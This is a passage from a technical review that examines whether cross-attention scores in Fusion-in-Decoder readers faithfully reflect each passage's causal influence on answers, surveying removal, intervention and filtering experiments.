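Jain and Wallace's second argument is that different attention weights can give the same prediction. They kept a trained model fixed, replaced its attention weights for one text at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. In one negative film review, the original weights favored the word "waste", but they found other weights that favored "was" and gave the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

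Jain and Wallace searched systematically for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence they found was close to the maximum. They argue that if two such different patterns give the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

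Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected this argument. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also pointed out that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. A binary classifier reduces a film review of 179 words to a single number, and many weighted averages give the same number.

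Wiegreffe and Pinter supported this with experiments on the same kind of model. Fixing all attention weights to be equal barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for classifying news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, and attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. For detecting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds and found that, for records without diabetes, the attention already varied widely between runs.

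Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original, $\hat{y}$ stands for predictions and $\alpha$ for attention weights. TVD is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors different attention. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy, with predictions that differed by 0.014 on average and a divergence in attention of 0.41. So trained models can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found by changing one text at a time.

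Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. They take this as evidence that ordinary attention picks out meaningful words. I agree, but a word can be informative about the right label without having influenced the original model's decision, so the test measures what would be called relevance for passages more than contribution.

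An alternative attention pattern should be harder to find for a FiD reader than for a binary classifier, because the reader has to choose among thousands of possible first tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the CNN task, the most open-ended in Jain and Wallace's experiments, was also the hardest to manipulate by shuffling. However, a FiD reader has 144 sets of weights per answer token, which would give an adversary more freedom.

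The easiest way to change FiD's attention weights without changing the answer would be to move attention from one passage that states the answer to another that also states it. The original weights could still correctly show which copy the reader used. Alternative weights that moved all attention to irrelevant passages and still produced the answer would be more damaging, because they would suggest that the reader didn't need the passages.

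Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied classification tasks in which the label depends on one small segment of the input. They showed that training can produce accurate models whose attention fails to identify that segment, and that methods that encourage sparse attention helped. A high EM score therefore doesn't guarantee that a FiD reader's attention identifies the passage the answer depends on.

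### Weights without values

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) objected that attention weights alone ignore the length of the value vectors. They measured the length of the whole term, $\lVert \tilde{\alpha}_j\, W_O v_j \rVert$, which differs from the token measure in *Atlas* by including $W_O$.

Many heads in BERT give a large share of their attention to a special token that separates two texts. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's vectors are short, and that they tend to be shortest where the attention weight is largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Attention appears to go to this token when a head has no information to collect. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights are less systematically misleading.

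They also tested cross-attention in a German-to-English translation model, which has the same encoder-decoder layout as FiD. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest term, then compared the pairs with reference alignments. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights cut the error rate from 47.7% to 41.4%. The largest weight had often been on the German end-of-sentence token, whose vectors were again short.

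The early decoder layers attended to the source of the English word just written, and the later ones to the source of the word about to be written. Pairing the early layers' attention with the word just written gave much lower error rates, 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. At FiD's first answer position, the decoder hasn't written a word yet. This may partly explain why Izacard and Grave got better results from the first position than from averaging over all positions.

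A low alignment error means that the measure finds the right source word, which is closer to relevance than to faithfulness. But the argument about lengths follows from the formula for attention, so it doesn't depend on this test. FiD may have a similar problem if its heads concentrate attention on end markers or punctuation in the hundred inputs.

For several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors before measuring the length. Extending this to all tokens of a passage gives

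$$\Big\lVert \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}_j\, W_O\, v_j \Big\rVert$$

This is the exact length of what the passage adds to one layer's output, including any cancellation between tokens or heads.

### Cross-attention in speech recognition

In the closest recent test of cross-attention, *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied three encoder-decoder models with 125 to 878 million parameters. The models transcribe English or Italian, and two also translate between them. For comparison with the cross-attention scores, they built saliency maps by masking random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measuring how much each output token's probabilities changed. They built a second set of maps by setting random encoder output vectors to zero, which leaves out the encoder's mixing of information and tests only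 how the decoder uses the encoder's output.

| Cross-attention compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effect of masking the recording | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Effect of zeroing encoder outputs | 0.52 to 0.75 |

The correlations for the recording use each model's best layer or its average over layers. So mixing in the encoder explains part of the disagreement, but much of it remains where the decoder reads the vectors directly. That remainder matters more for FiD, because mixing does not affect its passage totals.

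Papi and colleagues conclude from these correlations that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance, but this treats a correlation as a share. The proportion of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for is the square of the correlation, which is roughly 24% to 40% for the recording and 27% to 56% for the encoder outputs. The saliency maps are also estimates, and errors in them lower the correlation even if attention is accurate.

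Averaging over heads and layers helped considerably. In the smallest model, the average over all of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the effect of masking the recording, while no single head exceeded 0.52 and some had almost no correlation. The first two layers had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 in every model, but including them in the average did little harm. These results give some support to the broad average that Izacard and Grave use.

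Papi and colleagues also deleted the parts of the recording that each method ranked highest and measured the damage to the transcript. On a scale where higher is better, attention scored 41.2 and saliency maps reduced to the same time resolution scored 52.9. Full maps scored 91.3, but they also distinguish sound frequencies, which attention cannot do, so 52.9 is the fairer comparison. Even that comparison favors the maps somewhat, because both the maps and the test rely on masking the recording.

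Speech recognition is a limited analogy for FiD. Each transcribed word comes from a short stretch of sound, usually in the same order as the words, and a transcription model can't guess most of a speech from memory. A FiD reader may already know the answer or find it in five passages, and either would weaken the link between a passage's attention score and the effect of removing that passage. But adding up attention over a whole passage should cancel some of the noise in single time steps, so the correlation for FiD could be higher or lower than in speech.

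*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention, since saliency methods exist to measure importance. The usual reason is that attention takes less time to compute. With the smallest speech model, Papi and colleagues needed about two and a half minutes to produce the output along with its attention, and about 27 hours to produce the saliency maps. In FiD, the difference is much smaller, because leave-one-out for a hundred passages needs only a hundred more decoder runs. That may be too much computation for every question in a training set, but a developer who wants to explain one wrong answer has little reason to rely on attention alone.

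### How the metric can decide the verdict

Tests of faithfulness also have flaws. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two popular metrics that treat each word's importance score as a probability. The sufficiency metric keeps each word with that probability and gives a method a high score if the model's output stays close to the original. The comprehensiveness metric removes each word with that probability and gives a method a high score if the output changes a lot.

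On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and attention got 0.052. But the random scores were larger, so they kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores did better because they left the model with most of what it needed to read.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, then averaging the results over different shares. With this correction, attention from the last layer did better than random scores on sufficiency in both models they tested (0.49 against 0.43, and 0.46 against 0.37). On comprehensiveness, the two were about level (0.77 against 0.78, and 0.51 against 0.50). Attention had ranked below random on sufficiency under the original metric only because of the size of its scores.

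The same flaw would be severe for FiD's passage scores. Attention shares add up to one over the hundred passages, so a test that used them as the probabilities of keeping each passage would keep one passage on average. With random scores between 0 and 1, it would keep 50 on average. Mean logits can be negative, so they can't be used as probabilities. A fair test would compare the scores by how they rank the passages, for example by removing the top ten under each.

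Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree even when both tests use the same number of passages. In the earlier case of two passages that state the same answer, a score that ranks one copy first does perfectly on sufficiency, because that copy alone is enough for the answer. With the same reader, the same score gets zero for comprehensiveness, because the other copy still supplies the answer when the first is removed.

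## What experiments show about attention and causal influence

Most experiments in the dispute over attention used text classifiers or speech models. Researchers have also intervened on FiD readers and their close relatives by setting attention weights to new values, changing words in a passage or removing passages one at a time. Few of these studies used the passage score itself, so most results bear on it only indirectly.

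### Forcing a reader to attend differently

Akimoto and colleagues found that a FiD reader's attention depends on the quality of the passages in its training data. They trained base-size readers on Natural Questions with ten passages per question, including one, two or three relevant ones. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained an accepted answer and a separate FiD model also gave an accepted answer after reading that passage alone. This excludes many passages that match an answer by accident, but it may not exclude the sentence about Ada Lovelace's death, because a model might well answer "London" after reading it.

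Each reader did best on lists like those it had trained on. With one relevant passage in ten, the reader trained on such lists scored 69.8 EM, while the reader trained with three relevant passages scored 53.9. With three relevant passages in ten, they scored 88.6 and 93.0. (The scores are far above the usual ones because every list contained an answer.)

To find out why, Akimoto and colleagues added up the attention weights on the relevant passages at the first answer position. The table gives these totals in percent for two kinds of test list. Each list has three relevant passages. The last row averages their figures over all 12 layers.

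| | 3 of 10 relevant, trained with 3 | 3 of 10 relevant, trained with 1 | 3 of 60 relevant, trained with 3 | 3 of 60 relevant, trained with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attention were equal | 30.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Layer 1 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Layer 6 | 33.9 | 36.2 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Layer 9 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 11.3 | 21.8 |
| Layer 12 | 39.1 | 42.9 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Mean of all layers | 38.2 | 41.7 | 7.8 | 11.6 |

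The reader trained on poorer lists attends more selectively, and the difference appears mainly from layer 7 on. The first six layers spread their attention almost evenly, so attention averaged over all layers is much less concentrated on relevant passages than attention in layer 9. Even the more selective reader gives most of its attention to irrelevant passages when there are 57 of them.

These readers differ only in their training lists, yet they give the same passages different shares for the same question. The passages' relevance hasn't changed, so the size of a share depends partly on the reader's training.

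Next, Akimoto and colleagues overrode the attention. With $n^+$ relevant and $n^-$ irrelevant passages in the list, they rescaled the weights in every layer so that each passage received a fixed total:

$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{1}{n^+ + r\,n^-}, \qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{r}{n^+ + r\,n^-}$$

The intervention gave each irrelevant passage $r$ times the attention of each relevant one, while tokens within a passage kept their relative weights. With three relevant passages, seven irrelevant ones and $r = 0.1$, each relevant passage gets 27% of the attention and each irrelevant one 2.7%. The values tested were $r = 1$, which treats all passages equally, 0.1 and 0. The intervention narrowed the gaps in accuracy between the readers on both kinds of list.

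Changing the attention changed the answers even though the text, the encoder's output and the model's parameters stayed the same, which is good evidence that attention matters causally. The result also shows that part of the difference between the readers came from where they attended, though some of the gap remained after the change.

With $r = 0$, the irrelevant passages have no weight in any layer, which amounts to removing them, and any two competent readers should become more alike when every remaining passage holds the answer. The setting $r = 1$ is a better test because it keeps all the passages. But every setting gives each relevant passage the same total attention, so the experiment can't show whether a relevant passage with more attention has more effect than one with less.

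A second intervention comes closer to that question because it doesn't use the relevance labels to set the weights. If $s_i$ is passage $i$'s share of the attention in a layer, the new share is

$$w_i = \frac{s_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k s_k^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. For example, $T = 2$ turns shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Akimoto and colleagues chose the best of seven temperatures on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The chosen temperature improved accuracy on lists whose quality differed from that of the training lists. Readers trained on poor lists needed higher temperatures, which made them less selective.

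The temperature never changes the order of the passages within a layer, so the gain must come from the gaps between their shares of attention. The answer therefore depends on how much attention each passage gets as well as on how the passages rank. Akimoto and colleagues tested only the base model, so larger readers could behave differently. Their relevance labels also came from another model.

### Copying an answer or remembering it

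In the substitution test described earlier, where "Milan" replaces "Stockholm", Farahani and Johansson gave *Atlas* questions that it could also answer from memory. *Atlas* usually switched to the false answer, so it was copying from the passage, and high attention to that passage would correctly identify the source.

They then used causal mediation analysis to find where in the network the copied answer travels. They first run the reader on the changed passage and save its internal state $M$ at one token, in one layer or a run of neighboring layers. Then they run it on the original passage, insert the saved state and measure how far the output shifts toward the false answer:

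$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = Y_{\text{original, with } M \text{ from changed}} - Y_{\text{original}}$$

As before, $Y$ is the log of the ratio of the false answer's probability to the true answer's. If inserting the state at "Milan" makes the reader answer "Milan" when the passage is about Stockholm, that state carries the copied answer.

Across 27 kinds of question, the states at the answer's own tokens had by far the largest effect, and those at other tokens had almost none. Highlighting the answer word would therefore correctly show what the reader copied, but whether the reader copied it depended on other words.

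Farahani and Johansson left the false answer in the passage and added noise to the vectors for either the subject (such as "Sweden") or the relation (such as "is the capital of"). Both kinds of noise weakened the copying by similar amounts. Restoring the original states showed that the subject and relation mattered most in the early layers and the answer tokens in the later ones. They interpret this as a check of whether the passage is relevant, followed by copying.

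Their examples suggest that the check can be crude. Given the sentence "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", *Atlas* named Milan as the capital of Sweden with a probability of 0.98, although the sentence doesn't mention capitals. It answered "Stockholm" when "in Sweden" was removed, and also when the sentence described Milan as the capital of Italy.

This difference in roles causes little trouble for a passage score, because "Milan" and "Sweden" count toward the same passage. A score for single tokens could miss the word that triggered the copying.

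Farahani and Johansson also found that feed-forward networks contributed more to copying than attention did. They traced tokens of the question and the passage, where the attention is the encoder's self-attention, so this is weaker evidence against cross-attention than it may appear. The decoder still needs cross-attention to use the result in its answer.

A larger limitation is that each test used a single passage, usually a templated sentence. A smaller test with real retrieved documents, also one at a time, gave similar results. With one passage, the attention weights sum to one whether the reader copies "Milan" from the passage or produces "Stockholm" from its parameters, so a score based on shares can't distinguish the two cases. A mean logit or a score that includes the length of the value vectors might, but the experiment didn't measure either. It also doesn't show how a reader selects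 from a hundred passages.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a related intervention on decoder-only models, which strengthened attention to the answer's words in a few layers and replaced the output of feed-forward networks associated with memory with their average output. Together, these changes shifted the models from remembered answers to answers in the context. Because the changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much the attention change did by itself, but it is consistent with the view that models can draw an answer either from the passages or from memory. The paper also reports that a single well-chosen attention head was good at locating the source of an answer.

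### Reordering passages by attention and by Shapley value

Enouen and colleagues scored the passages given to a large FiD reader by attention, Shapley value and Banzhaf value. They averaged attention using the rule that Izacard and Grave had found to work best. They then sorted each question's passages by each score and measured how early the relevant ones appeared. The table gives the area under the recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages come earlier.

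| Order of the passages | Natural Questions | MIRACL, human labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| Attention | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |
| Shapley | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf, others included half the time | 88.56 | 78.19 | 86.17 |
| Banzhaf, others included 10% of the time | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |

On Natural Questions, attention scores give about 96% of the improvement that Shapley values do, and they don't require removing any passages. A passage counts as relevant if it contains an accepted answer string.

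MIRACL is a search benchmark for which people labeled only about ten passages per question. Measured against these labels, most methods made the retriever's ranking worse, though attention worsened it slightly less than Shapley values did. Enouen and colleagues attribute this to missing labels, because moving a relevant but unlabeled passage to the top counts as an error. They had a large T5 model write a short answer from each passage labeled relevant, then also counted every passage containing one of these answers as relevant. With the extended labels, Shapley values scored 1.9 points above the retriever, while attention scored 0.2 points below it.

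The reader may have had less exposure to questions like MIRACL's, which might have made its attention less selective while the effects of removing passages remained informative. But the table gives only one figure for each method, without error estimates, and a model produced the extended labels, so a two-point gap on one benchmark is limited evidence.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't show whether attention and Shapley values agree. Suppose three passages in a list are relevant, and one score ranks them first, second and third while the other ranks them third, second and first. Both scores have the same recall, even though they rank different passages as the main source of the answer.

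Recall can also penalize a faithful score. In the Disney example, a faithful score would rank a passage about the wrong attraction first, which would lower recall.

The 10% version of the Banzhaf value probably does best for a similar reason, since it gives plenty of credit to every copy of a repeated answer. Recall is higher when a score finds more of the passages that contain the answer, including those the reader didn't need.

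Enouen and colleagues also ran the reader a second time on the passages with the highest Shapley values. The area under the resulting accuracy curve rose from 50.54 to 52.72 on Natural Questions. They didn't report the same test for attention, so their results don't show whether Shapley values, which take more computation, lead to better answers than attention scores do.

### Removing every passage in turn

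Hoffer and colleagues ran the largest removal experiment on an encoder-decoder reader. They gave the reader in their INTRA system 20 passages for each of 7,384 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require information from two passages. They then removed each passage in turn, for a total of 147,680 removals, and measured the drop in exact match (EM) and in the log-probability of the correct answer.

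INTRA's score is related to the average-logit score but isn't the same quantity. The system appends 64 trained tokens to the question, runs the decoder over a first list of passages from BM25 and collects the cross-attention queries at those tokens. It combines the queries from different layers and heads with learned weights. For each of the resulting query vectors $q_a$, it then finds the best match among the vectors $k_b$ that represent the passage:

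$$s(p) = \sum_a \max_{b \in p} \frac{q_a \cdot k_b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Training used labels for the passages that support each answer. The system also computes the score in a separate pass before the reader generates its answer, so the score doesn't measure what the decoder attends to while answering.

If INTRA represented each passage by one averaged vector, its formula would reduce to a single dot product, the same form as the average-logit score. When Hoffer and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, all supporting passages ranked in the top five for 48.9% of questions, compared with 71.2% when they kept a vector for every token. Picking the best-matching tokens therefore accounts for much of INTRA's success, and a plain average might also do worse in the removal test.

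The next table shows the effect of removal at each rank. Log-probabilities are in nats (natural logarithm). The last column is the drop in log-probability divided by the share of supporting passages.

| Rank by INTRA's score | Drop in EM (points) | Drop in log-probability (nats) | Supporting passages | Nats divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.43 | 72% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 40% | 2.0 |
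| 3 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 20% | 2.1 |
| 4–5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 6–10 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 3% | 2.3 |
| 11–20 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 1% | 4.0 |

A drop of 1.43 nats means the correct answer's probability falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Removing a passage below rank 5 makes almost no difference on average. The score therefore works well for identifying the few passages that substantially affect the answer.

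The last column suggests that it does so by finding supporting passages. If removing any other passage costs nothing, the column gives the average cost of removing a supporting one. That cost stays near 2 nats down to rank 10, so the effect of removal declines with rank mainly because fewer of the passages are supporting ones. (The figure for ranks 11 to 20 is rough, because it divides one small rounded number by another.)

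Hoffer and colleagues go further and write that the decoder relies less on supporting passages that INTRA ranks lower, but the figures in the same paragraph show the opposite. The drop from removing a supporting passage is 2.06 nats at rank 1 and 3.54 nats at ranks 11 to 20. Both figures fit the table, since 72% of 2.06 is 1.48, close to the 1.43 nats for all passages at rank 1. The error therefore appears to be in the sentence, not the figures. If anything, the decoder relies more on the lower-ranked supporting passages.

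Hoffer and colleagues also found that when both supporting passages were retrieved, the one with the higher score had the larger removal effect in only 47.3% of cases (95% interval 46.0% to 48.6%). They call this no better than chance, but it is slightly worse, since the interval is entirely below 50%.

The different roles of the two passages may explain this. In 5,288 of the questions, exactly one supporting passage contained the answer, and the other was a bridge to it. Removing the answer passage lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 6.05 nats, which divides its probability by more than 400. Removing the bridge lowered the log-probability by only 0.16 nats, which reduces the probability by about 15%. Yet INTRA ranked the bridge in its top five for 78.3% of questions and the answer passage for only 66.1%.

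Bridges probably rank well because they share words with the question. If they make up many of the supporting passages at rank 1, they lower the average effect of removing a supporting passage at that rank, which could produce the rise from 2.06 to 3.54 nats. Hoffer and colleagues emphasize that INTRA favors answer passages, but it does so only compared with a retriever trained on question similarity, which found 87.3% of the bridges and 55.0% of the answer passages.

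The small effect of the bridge shows that this reader could usually answer without it. In the invented two-step case above, by contrast, both passages had large effects. The reader may still have used the bridge, because another passage or the reader's memory may have supplied the same link, or the reader may have guessed, as in the example of the actor's salary.

Hoffer and colleagues also compared INTRA's score with a simpler one that matches the encoded question to the encoded passages. Both scores had a correlation of 0.072 with the change in EM, but no score could correlate very strongly with it, because most removals don't change whether the answer is right. A better measure is how often a score ranks a passage whose removal lowers the answer's log-probability by more than 0.5 nats above one whose removal lowers it by less. INTRA's score did this 78% of the time and the simpler score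 66%, where chance is 50%. The improvement could come from the decoder's queries or from training with labels, which the simpler score apparently lacked.

Ranking two supporting passages in the wrong order does little harm to retrieval as long as both reach the reader. The same error is serious if a system shows users only the top passage as the source of an answer, since the answer may hardly depend on that passage. These passage-removal experiments also concern the correct answer, so they can't show where the reader's mistakes came from.

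### Learning how much each head counts

INTRA learned its weights from relevance labels. AT2, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that gives each attention head its own coefficient, learns them from removal effects. If $A_{l,h}(p)$ is the attention that source $p$ receives in head $h$ of layer $l$, averaged over the tokens of the response, the score is

$$\tau(p) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, A_{l,h}(p)$$

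Training starts with equal coefficients, which give the plain average over heads and layers. It then adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the sources left in the context and the log-odds of the original response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

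The AT2 paper tests the scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with the ContextCite paper's two kinds of measure, which remove either the five highest-scoring sources or random sets of sources. On both models, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did when it used many removals per response. The plain attention average did worse throughout, especially on Phi-3.5-mini.

The attention weights in these models therefore contain much of the information needed to predict removal effects, but averaging them equally can lose it. The location of the useful heads also varies by model. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in Llama they were spread across the network, so a fixed rule such as "use the last layer" is unlikely to suit both.

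Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, so developers may need to learn them only once per model. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers more than keeping those ranked highest by the plain average.

AT2 should transfer easily to FiD, where removing passages takes little computation. But its success there would be little evidence for the ordinary passage score, which weights every head equally and isn't fitted to the effects of removals.

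Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report a much more negative result in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They removed single sentences from the prompts of decoder-only models and compared the effects with attention averaged over heads and layers. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about a passage, attention accounted for a median of only 0.2% of the variation in removal effects.

Two features of the design make such a low figure less surprising. First, the design mostly tests whether attention in one model predicts removal effects in another. Second, the effects have a sign, because Chlenski and colleagues measured the log-odds of "true" against "false", and a sentence can push the answer either way. Suppose four sentences get attention of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and have effects of 2, −2, 0.5 and −0.5. Attention then predicts the size of every effect perfectly, but its correlation with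 the signed effects is zero. This problem should be smaller for a FiD reader, because the passages it uses usually have a positive effect on the answer it writes.

It is harder to explain away their finding that averaged attention was almost the same in different open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, while removal effects agreed much less, at 0.399. If two models attend to the same sentences but depend on different ones, averaged attention can't accurately show what both models depend on.

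*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (2024) uses attention, together with the grammatical links between words, to choose an evidence passage for part of a response. Removing the chosen passage lowered that part's log-probability almost as much as removing the passage that a brute-force search found to matter most. The result held even when the attention came from a different model than the one that wrote the response.

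The paper presents this as a sign of the method's flexibility, but it also weakens the evidence for faithfulness. Attention in one model can't record what another model computed. It can still predict how removing a passage affects the other model if both models rely on the passage that plainly contains the answer. In that case, attention only has to be a good measure of relevance to pass the test.

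A case study by Chlenski and colleagues supports this reading. They used the effects of removing sentences from an open Qwen model's input to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. The guess was right 82% of the time for the third of questions with the strongest single-sentence support for Qwen's answer, but only 47% of the time for the rest. Almost any sensible score can look faithful on easy questions, so a demanding test needs questions where a passage's relevance differs from its contribution to the answer.

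### The missing test on ordinary FiD scores

None of these experiments compares a standard FiD reader's ordinary passage scores with how much its answer changes when each passage is removed. Akimoto and colleagues changed attention for whole groups of passages. Enouen and colleagues had attention scores and Shapley values for the same reader, but compared both with relevance rather than with each other. Farahani and Johansson used one passage at a time, and Hoffer and colleagues tested a different score.

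The missing test would be simple to run. For each question, a researcher would record Izacard and Grave's score for each of the hundred passages, along with the versions that use attention weights and value lengths, then mask each passage in turn and measure the drop in the log-probability of the reader's original answer. On the Natural Questions test set, this would take 361,000 short decoder runs. The main results would be the rank correlation between scores and drops within each question, and how often the highest-scoring passage also causes the largest drop.

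Those figures should be reported separately for right and wrong answers, and for questions the reader can and can't answer without passages. Where several passages state the same answer, masking them one at a time can make each one look useless, so it would be better to mask them together. The comparison should also be repeated with attention scores from a second FiD reader. If those scores predicted the effects of removing passages from the first reader's input equally well, the score would be measuring something about the passages that any reader could detect, and there would be little reason to treat it as an account of how the first reader reached its answer.

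## Filtering passages and tokens by a threshold

Dropping low-scoring text to save time requires less of attention scores than explaining an answer does, because low scores only have to fall on text the reader can do without. The order of the high scores hardly matters. When Izacard and Grave kept the ten highest-scoring passages out of a hundred, the reader lost only 1.4 points of EM. But they fixed the number at ten in advance, and some questions require more passages than others.

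### Five rules for what to keep

Let $s_i$ be passage $i$'s share of the attention, so that the shares of all $N$ passages sum to one. Filters use five kinds of rule:

- A fixed count keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores.
- A top percentage keeps the highest-scoring $p$% of the list.
- An absolute cut-off keeps every passage with $s_i \ge t$.
- A multiple of the uniform share keeps every passage with $s_i \ge c/N$, where $1/N$ is what each passage would get if attention were equal.
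- A total-weight rule goes down the list from the highest score and stops as soon as the kept shares add up to $P$.

Suppose a reader with one attention head receives ten passages, and the retriever then adds ninety more, each exactly as weak as the weakest of the ten. If no logit changes, the softmax divides every original attention share by 2.8.

| Passage | Share among 10 | Share among 100 |
|---|---|---|
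| A | 0.45 | 0.161 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.043 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.021 |
| Each weak passage (6, then 96) | 0.02 | 0.007 |

With the settings below, every rule keeps A, B and C from the list of ten, but the same settings give very different results on the list of a hundred.

| Rule | Setting | Kept of 10 | Kept of 100 | Attention dropped from the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 3 | 3 | 3 | 71% |
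| Top percentage | 30% | 3 | 30 | 50% |
| Absolute cut-off | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 84% |
| Multiple of uniform share | 1/N | 3 | 4 | 69% |
| Total weight | 80% | 3 | 72 | 20% |

The absolute cut-off now drops B and C, although neither their text nor their logits changed. The average share fell from 0.10 to 0.01, so the cut-off, which used to equal the average, is now ten times the average. Because the shares sum to one, at most $1/t$ passages can reach a cut-off of $t$. If twenty passages were equally useful and split all the attention equally, each would have a share of 0.05, and a cut-off of 0.10 would remove them all.

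A cut-off of $1/N$ adjusts to the length of the list and always keeps at least one passage, since the highest share can't be below the average. But it keeps D here, because the weak passages lower the average.

The total-weight rule keeps 72 passages because the weak ones together hold 69% of the attention. It is the only one of the five rules that directly limits how far the filter can move a head's output. As derived earlier, dropping a total weight $a$ moves the output by at most $2aB$ if no value vector is longer than $B$. *Very Efficient Listwise Multimodal Reranking for Long Documents* (2026) uses a similar bound to justify dropping image tokens that carry little total weight. Dropping 69% gives a limit of about $1.4B$, when the largest possible change is $2B$, so a developer who drops that much has to rely on experiments instead. Testing passages one at a time isn't enough, because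 each of the 96 weak passages might look harmless alone, as most low-ranked passages did in Hoffer and colleagues' removals.

Keeping a fixed number or percentage of passages or tokens requires only a ranking, so mean logits can be used directly. The other rules require converting the logits to shares of a total, because mean logits have no fixed zero and can be negative. For example, a cut-off of 1.5 keeps one of three passages with mean logits of 2, 1 and 0, but would keep all three if every logit were 10 higher.

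A softmax converts the mean logits into shares, but the shares depend on the softmax temperature. The second of these passages has a share of 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.2 keeps it only in the first case.

### Token Filtering

Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, applied the percentage rule to single tokens. Their concern was long answers. The encoder runs once per question, but the decoder repeats its cross-attention over all passages for every token it writes. In their measurements the decoder took more than half of the total time after only 15 output tokens, and nearly all of it for long answers. Their method, Token Filtering, shortens the input once, early in the answer:

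1. Encode the passages and write the answer as usual up to output token $t$.
2. At decoder layer $l$, average each input token's attention weight over the $h$ heads:

$$S_{t,l} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} A^{i}_{t,l}$$

3. Sort the input tokens of all passages together by this score and keep the top $p$%.
4. Delete the keys and values of all other tokens in every decoder layer, and write the rest of the answer from what remains.

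With a hundred inputs at the maximum length of 235 tokens and $p = 10$, the decoder's input shrinks from 23,500 tokens to 2,350. The number of tokens kept per passage isn't fixed, so one passage may keep most of its tokens and another none. Deleting 90% of the tokens probably removes less than 90% of the information, because the remaining vectors still carry some information about the deleted tokens near them.

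The method does not speed up generation before token $t$, so it is unsuitable for answers of two or three words. Berchansky and colleagues tested it on ELI5 (questions from a Reddit forum for plain explanations), MS MARCO (Bing queries) and a version of Natural Questions where the reader must write out the whole passage containing the answer. They required at least 150 output tokens on ELI5 and 50 on the other two. Their Natural Questions results are therefore not comparable with the short-answer results in other papers.

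To test whether the tokens with the most attention come from the relevant text, they took 1,000 ELI5 questions and included the gold passage (the one the benchmark lists as most relevant) among the hundred passages for each. For each decoder layer and output position, they selected the 10% of input tokens with the most attention and counted how many came from the gold passage. The gold passage's share was highest in layers 2 and 3 of the 12-layer decoder. In most layers, its share peaked around the 20th output token and then declined. In layer 2, it supplied more of the selected tokens than any other passage throughout the answer, while most passages supplied less than 1%, the share each would have in an even split.

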